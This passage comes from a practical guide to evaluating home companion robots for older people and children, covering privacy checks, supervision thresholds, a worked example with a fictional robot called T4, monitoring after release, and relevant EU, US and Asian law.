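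Visitors have not signed any agreement about the robot. Embodied warned that Moxie might record anyone within range, including other people in the home. Hassan asked Bondu what protection it gave children who talk to a toy that belongs to another family. A robot could also record a nurse's phone call about a different patient.

Other members of the household may have agreed to the robot reluctantly or not at all. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (Xu, Kirkorian and colleagues, 2026), one mother sometimes turned the robot off because reminders meant for others distracted her. Someone who dislikes the microphone likewise has to switch the robot off for everyone or put up with it.

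People also forget that the microphone is there, much as the Roomba owners stopped noticing their vacuum cleaners. Xu and colleagues avoided this with a robot that listened only while someone held down a bumper, and they gave families opaque tape to cover its camera. This design suits a robot that chats, but a robot that listens for falls cannot wait for someone to press a bumper.

A remote software update can change a robot after someone has agreed to live with it. A person who took home an ElliQ in 2023, for example, agreed to a device that had no language model or carer's app.

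The monthly conversation about study consent should cover the data the robot collects. The visitor can ask the user who could read what she told the robot yesterday and whether it can hear them now, then ask her to make it stop listening. Next, the visitor shows her an entry from her record for that week. If the entry surprises her, she has not understood what the robot keeps, however well she answered the questions. The team should repeat the check after a software update that changes what the robot records or sends, and when a new person joins the household or the family app. If six of twenty users cannot make the robot stop listening, the team should redesign the control before retraining the users.

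To check whether visitors notice that something may be recording them, the team can send colleagues who have not heard about the robot to have tea with the user, if she agrees. Afterwards, the team asks each colleague whether anything in the room might have been recording. If most of them noticed nothing, the robot needs a clearer light or a card beside it.

Xi and Oehlberg's participants wanted to do much of this checking themselves. Don, 71, asked for a grid showing who may see what and a log of what the robot had told people, because "the audit trail tells you what did happen". He also imagined a weekly session where the robot would show him what it had inferred about him. John proposed testing the user's understanding before she could move on to more complicated settings. He also wanted an expiry date on what the robot may say in public, with regular checks on whether the user's thinking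 has changed.

These six people were healthy, used smartphones and had never lived with a social robot, so their enthusiasm for weekly reviews might fade after a few months. But the social work researcher Clara Berridge told Eckart (2023), in *Q&A*, that older people rarely get to make such choices. One participant, Karen, said that her mother could not have managed any of it once illness had affected her brain. For someone in that position, the person she has named to speak for her takes over the settings. Another participant, Historic, wanted a second person to witness important changes, which is a sensible protection where relatives disagree or one of them wants to use the robot to spy.

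### Reading a child's conversations every night

Xu and colleagues placed a small robot called Misty with ten families for about a week each. It led the children, mostly aged 9 to 12, through a morning checklist and asked them about their day at school. The robot ran mostly by itself, but every night a researcher checked its logs and updated the family's schedule. The team also read the conversations between child and robot "to ensure the safety of the children involved".

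The case for reading everything is strong because the robot relied on a commercial language model, and nobody could have listed its replies in advance. Reading everything also avoids depending on software to flag danger, which Bondu failed to do in Common Sense Media's test. Xu and colleagues told the families what the system captured and when, and ran the robot on a separate network.

The conversations were more private than the team had planned for. It had chosen a commercial model over one on its own computers partly because it did not expect "overly sensitive conversations". But a 10-year-old girl told Misty that it was her new best friend, like a sibling she could talk to, and other children talked about school more openly than they did at home. One father noticed that his daughter had told the robot how she did on a test but had told him only the fun parts. He was pleased to find out,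 though she might not have been pleased that he did. A child who knows that a researcher and her father are listening may stop mentioning the things a safety check is meant to catch. The study did not measure whether this happened.

Nightly reading is also slow. If a child says something alarming at breakfast, the researcher sees it about twelve hours later. At ten minutes a home, a programme with 1,000 robots would also need 167 hours of reading every night, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Results from a study that relies on nightly reading apply only to robots whose conversations somebody reads.

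The options below give outsiders less to read, and each leaves something out.

| Option | What outsiders learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything nightly | All that anyone said near the robot | Anything urgent before nightfall |
| Event summaries ("answered 3 of 4 reminders") | Routines and absences | Harmful speech |
| On-device processing | Nothing, unless the robot sends an alert | Faults that destroy the robot's own memory; harm that sets off no alert |
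| Review only after an alarm | A few minutes around each alarm | Harm that builds slowly, such as a growing delusion |
| Rooms the robot may not enter | Nothing seen in those rooms | A fall in the bathroom |

A weekly summary such as "answered 26 of 28 reminders" is enough to reassure a woman's daughter. A daily list would also reveal that the woman is out on Thursdays. Engineers need more detailed logs to explain failures, but those can stay on the robot until something breaks.

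On-device processing keeps speech from the company, but a burglar or a curious relative could still get at it. Xu and colleagues point out that a weaker model's errors can harm children, and that models able to run on modest hardware are improving fast. An evaluator should repeat the speech tests on whichever model runs inside the robot, since results for a larger model do not carry over.

For a carer to review an alarm, the robot needs to keep only the last few minutes of sound, which it can overwrite unless an alarm goes off. The emergency listener with one false alarm a month would raise about 13 alarms a year. If each alarm gave a carer ten minutes of sound, she would hear a little over two hours from her mother's home in a year, nearly all of it from false alarms. If the robot first asked whether the user was all right, the number of alarms would fall to about four and the sound to 40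 minutes. Cutting false alarms improves privacy as well as the chance of prompt help.

A mobile robot can be barred from certain rooms, but its microphone can still pick up sound through a closed door. The team should play a recorded conversation in the bathroom with the door shut and the robot in the hallway, then check whether any of the conversation appears in the robot's transcript. A bathroom that is off limits to the robot also needs another way to call for help, such as a pull cord.

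For a healthy user, weekly summaries with review after an alarm are probably enough. For a child, or someone whose delusions a robot might feed, a named clinician or parent should read more at first and less later if nothing turns up. A child old enough to understand should know who is reading.

Strict privacy can be dangerous. In Karen's story for Xi and Oehlberg, a woman tells her robot to keep her medicines secret, then collapses at home, and the robot refuses to tell the emergency crew what she takes. Don was happy for the robot to call somebody if he was on the floor with a heart attack, but not to pass on his prescriptions otherwise. The team should write down such exceptions and stage both an emergency and an ordinary situation. The robot passes if it gives the medicine list to a paramedic during the emergency and refuses it to a neighbour on an ordinary afternoon.

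### What to test

**Network traffic.** Staff of Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal recorded the traffic between a Miko 3 and its maker's servers. They found that the robot contacted the company very often, and questioned whether this fitted the company's promise to collect as little data as possible. An evaluator can record traffic in a real home for two weeks, note every server the robot contacts, when it does so and how much data it sends, and compare the results with the privacy policy. Tests in a laboratory, or on a separate network like the one Xu and colleagues used, won't show how the robot behaves alongside the family's phones, television and old router.

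The most useful check is to hold a conversation next to the idle robot and record its network traffic. Compressed speech takes about 7 megabytes an hour, so an idle robot that sends 50 megabytes a day could be sending about seven hours of talk. Low traffic does not prove that the robot is keeping conversations private. An hour of talk as text takes only about 50 kilobytes, so a robot that transcribes speech itself could send a whole day's conversation almost unnoticed. Encryption hides the content, so the evaluator should ask the maker for a decrypted example session, as the senators did, and check that its size and timing match the recorded traffic.

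**Independent security testing.** A certification badge is not enough evidence that a robot is secure. Bondu advertised two certifications before the leak, and the senators had to ask Miko what testing its certifier had done. The buyer should see a dated report from testers the maker does not control, giving the software version and listing what they tested. The tests should cover the staff console and the family app as well as the robot, because researchers found the Bondu leak without touching a toy.

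**Length of update support.** The maker's promise of security updates should run from the purchase of the last robot. If a maker promises five years of updates from a model's launch in 2025, and a city buys the robots in 2027 to use for five years, they will go without security updates for the last two.

**Deletion on request.** Intuition Robotics' *California Consumer Privacy Rights* allows users in California, or an agent they authorise, to ask what data the company holds and to have it deleted. To test this, the evaluator tells the robot something odd, such as that a blue giraffe lives in Lisbon, and checks that it appears in the transcript. The evaluator then asks for deletion, waits for the period the maker promised, requests a copy of all remaining data, and asks the robot where the giraffe lives. The maker should also state in writing when its backups expire and whether its suppliers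 have deleted their copies, because outsiders can't check either. The study team has to search its own files for copies too.

**Death of the user.** What should happen to the robot and the private information in it is still an open question. "We don't know the answers," the researcher behind the co-design study told Sweatman (2026) in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*, and she is now asking older people. For now, the team can ask each user at the start whether to erase everything, leave it to a named person or give it to the study, and erase it if the user doesn't choose. The team can then rehearse a death with an invented user. A relative without the password reports the death, and the team records how long the company takes to stop the reminders, close the family app and delete the account. If the robot may have contributed to a death, the company should lock the logs for the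 reviewers and delete them only when the review ends.

**Closure of the company.** In its *Closing FAQs*, Embodied promised to delete all personal data securely when it dissolved, but also said it was looking for a new owner for Moxie. A new owner might want the children's histories as well as the software, and once the company had dissolved, no staff would be left to answer questions about what it deleted. The contract should therefore require fresh consent from each family before any transfer, and require the fund that keeps the servers running to pay someone outside the company to confirm the deletion.

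## Decide when supervision can be reduced

At the end of a trial, the evaluator has separate findings on harm, rescues, use, benefit, dependence and privacy, but the buyer wants to know whether the robot can run with less supervision. It is safest to decide about one level of supervision at a time, for example whether staff can stop watching the logs if users can still phone a helpline.

### Criteria for moving down one rung

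The thresholds below are examples for that step in homes of older people living alone. The team should set its own before anyone sees results. If the trial found no benefit, the team should return the robot and need not consider reducing supervision.

| Criterion | Example threshold | Why it matters once nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events the robot contributed to | 95% upper bound below one per ten home-years | Staff may have prevented some during the trial |
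| Time between rescues | 30 days on average, 14 in the worst home | The user or her family has to do the rescuing |
| Recovery without the user's help | The robot recovers by itself from 90% of breakdowns | Nobody will restart it remotely |
| Homes still active | Half of all homes that received a robot, after six months | An unused robot still has a battery and a cable |
| Emotional dependence | No unexplained finding | It could grow unnoticed |
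| Privacy and security | No open finding | One leak can expose every home |
| Removal plan | Rehearsed, with the money in place | The maker may close without warning |

Results from watched homes are weak evidence about unwatched ones. The team can get better evidence by rehearsing unsupervised use in the last two months. Staff keep watching, but leave a broken robot alone unless someone is in danger, a stopping rule applies or the robot hasn't worked for three days. Users need to know about this and agree to it beforehand.

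### A companion robot in 40 homes

Suppose a city has lent a tabletop companion robot, the fictional T4, to 40 people over 75 for six months. The robot chats, gives reminders and can call a relative. Staff monitor its status remotely. The city now wants to place 500 robots and end the remote monitoring, leaving users with a helpline.

Forty homes for six months make 20 home-years. Early departures and days nobody can account for reduce this to 18, or 6,570 robot-days.

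| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Serious events | None; upper bound 0.17 per home per year | Fail |
| Time between rescues | 45 days on average, 16 in the worst home | Pass |
| Recovery without help | 219 of 365 breakdowns (60%) | Fail |
| Homes still active | 24 of 40 (60%) | Pass |
| Emotional dependence | One user's outings halved because her friend had moved away | Pass |
| Privacy and security | Deletion failed at first, worked after a repair | Pass |
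| Removal plan | Reminders ran for a week without the company's servers; funds held outside the company | Pass |

The T4 has not hurt anyone, but it fails the first criterion. By the rule of three, 18 home-years without a serious event are consistent with a rate as high as one per six home-years, or about 83 a year in 500 homes. More testing can supply the evidence the city lacks.

The robots' failure to recover from freezes is a real fault. During the trial, staff restarted frozen robots 110 times, and users or relatives did so 36 times. At the same rate, about eight robots a day would freeze across 500 homes, and each would stay frozen until someone noticed and restarted it.

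The logs showed 27 homes still active, but in three of them the user was mostly repeating requests that the robot had misunderstood, so the evaluator counted 24. This correction can be large. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) looks back on a 20-week study of smart-speaker medication reminders for seven people with mild cognitive impairment and their care partners. About 38% of all user interactions came from misunderstandings, when people rephrased their answers or asked why the speaker thought they had not taken a tablet.

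The city should therefore not place 500 unwatched robots. It can have the maker add a program that restarts frozen software, and check in the laboratory that a restart never cuts off a call for help. It can then place 70 more robots for six months with the remote staff still watching, using the last two months as the rehearsal. If the team can again account for 90% of the days, that gives 31.5 home-years. If no serious events occur, the upper bound on their rate would be 0.095 per home per year, just under the threshold, without relying on the 18 home-years from the old software.

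Supervision should be reduced in new homes only if they resemble the earlier ones. If few of the first 40 users had dementia, people with dementia should stay under live supervision.

Even a fairly safe robot could fail this second test. If the T4 caused one serious event per fifty home-years, it would have a 53% chance of getting through 31.5 home-years without one. If one event occurred, and the reviewers found the cause and allowed the trial to continue, the city would need about 47 home-years in all to pass. Even if the T4 passes, 500 homes could still see up to 48 serious events a year. A city that finds this too many can tighten the threshold to one per fifty home-years, which takes 150 event-free home-years, or 200 robots placed for nine months before the city buys the rest.

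### Why a good average is not enough

Averaging scores across the criteria can hide serious failures. If a buyer scored the T4 out of ten, with 4 for serious events, 4 for recovery, 8 for use and 9 for everything else, the average would be a respectable 7.4. But other users' enjoyment and a well-rehearsed removal plan do not help the woman whose robot froze before she fell.

The team needs to weigh benefit against risk when it sets the thresholds. A robot that greatly reduces loneliness may justify a looser limit on harm than one that only tells the time. If the team can still trade one criterion for another after seeing the results, it will nearly always find a reason to release the robot.

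Requiring a robot to pass seven separate tests will stop some good robots by chance. If a good robot had an independent 10% chance of failing each test, it would fail at least one 52% of the time. This is a reason to run larger trials and to collect more data after a narrow failure, but not to average the results, because averaging would also let through a robot with a dangerous fault.

### Monitoring after release

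When staff stop watching the logs, the city will hear about trouble only through channels it has already set up.

Reducing supervision first requires a register of robots and users. Each entry gives the robot's serial number, software and language-model version, address, installation date and level of supervision, along with any user impairment that affects safety and a person to phone. To test the register, someone picks a software version, phones every home that has it and counts how many answer by the end of the day. If 60 of 500 homes are unreachable, a warning about a faulty battery would miss them too.

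A city needs a single phone number for incident reports and a rough estimate of how many to expect. If users fall once every two years on average, 500 users will have about 250 falls a year, or five a week. A city that hears of only one fall a week is missing about four in five, and is probably missing other harms too.

Home visits can find problems that nobody reports. Staff should choose the homes at random, because people who volunteer for a visit are likely to be the happiest users, and should include homes where the robot has gone quiet. If a fault affects one home in twenty, 25 visits a month give staff a 72% chance of finding it in the first month and a 92% chance within two months. At three hours each, these visits take 75 hours a month, about half a full-time job.

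A stopping rule pauses a function, while a recall removes the robot or permanently disables it. Reasonable triggers for a recall are a single battery fire, a second serious injury with the same cause, a harmful reply that returns after the maker has announced a repair, or the end of security updates. The city needs its own triggers because makers may wait for publicity before they act. *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (Hinduja, 2026) recounts that the maker of the Kumma teddy bear withdrew it and ran a safety audit after PIRG published its findings.

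A recall also separates people from a robot they may depend on. Unless the danger is immediate, the city should follow the removal plan, including the notice beforehand and the phone calls afterwards.

### When a changed robot is a new system

When the maker changes a robot's language model, most of what the evaluator learned about its speech no longer applies, even though the robot looks the same. The evaluator should treat the robot as a new system for every hazard the change could affect. A new cloud service can matter as much, because it may alter how quickly the robot answers, what it does when the connection drops and who can read the data.

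| What changed | Tests to repeat | Earlier evidence that still counts |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, or its version | Repeated speech tests, including long conversations, self-harm, delusions and the farewell; a short home stay; checks on use and dependence | Battery, cable, movement |
| Cloud service or speech recognition | Network cuts, delays, staged emergency calls, network traffic, deletion of data | Battery, cable |
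| Emergency listener's settings | Staged calls; a month's count of false alarms | Everything else |
| Battery or charger | Heat and charging tests; a home stay of several months | Speech, privacy |
| One line of a script | Someone listens to the new line | Everything else |

Measures of use need a new baseline because people talk to the new system differently. Zubatiy's team is now testing Robin, a voice agent with a language model that speaks first at two agreed times a day. The team's older smart speakers mostly handled single commands, but conversations with Robin can last more than five minutes. Someone may also hear the weather and the day's activities from Robin without needing to reply, and the log then looks the same as if she had been out. One participant asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it just work?" Zubatiy and colleagues now interview people every week and recommend putting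 what users say ahead of counts. That is sensible for judging benefit, but estimating how often a reminder fails still requires a count.

The robot's maker may not know that its supplier has changed the model. The contract should name the model version, require a month's notice of any change and let the city postpone it. The evaluator can also ask a test robot the same 50 questions every night and look for sudden changes in its answers.

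An update should go to a few homes first. If 25 homes each have 30 exchanges a day with the robot, they produce 10,500 in two weeks. If a reviewer checks 5% of these and finds nothing harmful, harmful replies could still be as common as about one in 175, so the trial release cannot replace the laboratory tests. The maker should keep the old version ready until the trial ends.

### European law in December 2026

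Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that exploits people's age, disability or social situation in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. Since 2 August 2026, it has also required makers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that this summer's amendments did not postpone that duty.

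The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets later dates for the stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, such as risk management, logging and human oversight. They apply from 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A robot that infers emotions from a face or voice probably falls under the first date. Many companion robots will fall under neither, because a function that only assists the user or adds convenience does not count as a safety function. An emergency listener might count as one, since it is meant to reduce a risk to health, but to fall under the second date it would also have to be part of a regulated product that needs outside approval.

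Models already on sale when the high-risk rules take effect are exempt until the maker significantly changes the design. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, which matters to a city that lends out robots.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency. It covers powered assemblies with at least one moving part, but excludes household appliances, audio and video equipment and information technology that EU electrical or radio rules cover (Council of the European Union, 2023). It probably covers a wheeled robot with an arm, such as Hobbit. It does not cover a doll that only talks, and whether it covers a tabletop robot with a swivelling head is open to dispute. A covered robot must not become dangerous when its power or network fails, and its design must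 address psychological stress from interacting with it.

The 2026 amendments also took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that this leaves the safeguards unsettled. The rules for AI in other products start on the same date, so the main problem is that nobody yet knows what the machinery rules will require.

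The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72, according to the European Commission's online guide, *Cyber Resilience Act*. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The reporting duty covers robots already sold, even those the maker no longer supports, but the other duties generally apply to older products only if someone substantially modifies them after that date, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A leak like Bondu's might not trigger a report, because the company found that only the two researchers had got in.

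These laws do not reliably trigger re-testing. Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is "substantial" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it requires new guards, protective devices or measures for stability or strength. A planned change of language model would rarely qualify, so buyers should write the re-tests into the contract.

Whether a robot is legally a medical device depends on what its maker says it is for. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers products that the maker intends for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease, and both labels and advertisements count as evidence of that intent. American law also depends on intended use. A robot sold to keep people company is not a medical device, but one sold to treat depression is, and its maker needs clinical evidence. ElliQ's depression screening and fall-risk assessments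 are closer to medical uses than its entertainment features are.

### American and Asian rules on AI companions

New York's law on AI companions has applied since 5 November 2025. It requires operators to detect talk of suicide or self-harm, refer the user to crisis services and regularly disclose that the companion is an AI, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Oregon's and Washington's will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counted twelve states with such laws by mid-2026, though its list names eleven.

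Most of these laws were written with phone apps in mind, but their wording can cover a robot. Washington's law covers AI with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) adds that the system must create a "sustained human-like relationship" with the user, and that the law excludes tools used only for customer service or productivity. ElliQ appears to fit this definition, so Washington, whose Medicaid programme pays for the robot, will probably also regulate its conversation. Users in Washington and Oregon will be able to sue.

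New York's five-year ban on making, distributing and selling toys with AI chatbots explicitly covers talking dolls and robots, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation (Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years*, 2026). The state announced the ban on 24 November, and it takes effect 90 days after signing. California will pause sales of such toys to children under 16 (Belsky, *When a toy becomes a friend*, 2026). Hinduja argues that researchers will know no more when a ban ends than when it began. That is a fair worry for home trials, because lending a robot to families might count as distribution. A team planning a trial in New York should ask a lawyer first.

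South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a product uses generative AI. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and emotional conversation. They include reminders to take a break after two hours and emergency contacts for older users. The draft seems to cover talking dolls, though a buyer should check the latest version.

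| Law | Evidence it requires | Gap for a home robot |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, duties now in force | The user knows it is an AI | Whether someone with dementia remembers this |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Risk management, logs, oversight, monitoring after sale | Many companion robots fall outside |
| Machinery Regulation | Technical file; safe behaviour when power or network fails | Most of what the robot says |
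| Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of attacks; secure design from December 2027 | Harm without a security breach |
| Medical device law | Clinical evidence for the maker's claims | Robots sold only for company |
| US companion laws | Disclosure; a protocol for talk of self-harm | Falls, missed reminders, breakdowns |

None of these laws requires the maker of a companion robot to test it in a minimum number of homes, count rescues, report how many people gave it up, check on users after removal or set money aside for closing down. The T4 could comply with every law that applies to it and still fail two of the city's seven criteria.

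### A checklist for someone else's study

A reader with ten minutes should first check what outside help the robots had, how many homes received one, and how the team looked for harm. A study that is vague about these points can make almost any robot look good.

| The study should report | Be wary if |
|---|---|
| The claim, and the result that would have disproved it | The claim fits the results suspiciously well |
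| Software and model versions, with the date of each change | It pools results from before and after an update |
| Who could help, at what hours and how fast | It calls the robot "autonomous" but mentions remote staff |
| People approached, refused, excluded, installed and finished | Only those who finished appear |
| Robot-days, and home-years for each group of users | A few people with dementia stand for all |
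| How the team looked for harm, and the upper bound on its rate | "No adverse events" rests on nobody having complained |
| Tasks due, completed, failed and never attempted | The success rate covers attempts only |
| Every rescue, who did it, and the longest outage | It counts only "critical" failures |
| Missing logs, and the result if those tasks all failed | Days without logs disappear |
| Share of installed homes still active at the end | It averages use among active homes |
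| A comparison group measured on the same dates | Scores improved but everyone had a robot |
| Human contact, sleep and loneliness before, during and after | It asks only whether people liked the robot |
| Who could read the data, and what outside testers found | A certification badge is the only evidence |
| What happened to the robots and their users afterwards | The account stops at the last questionnaire |
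| Who paid, and who judged whether the robot caused harm | The maker's staff did both |
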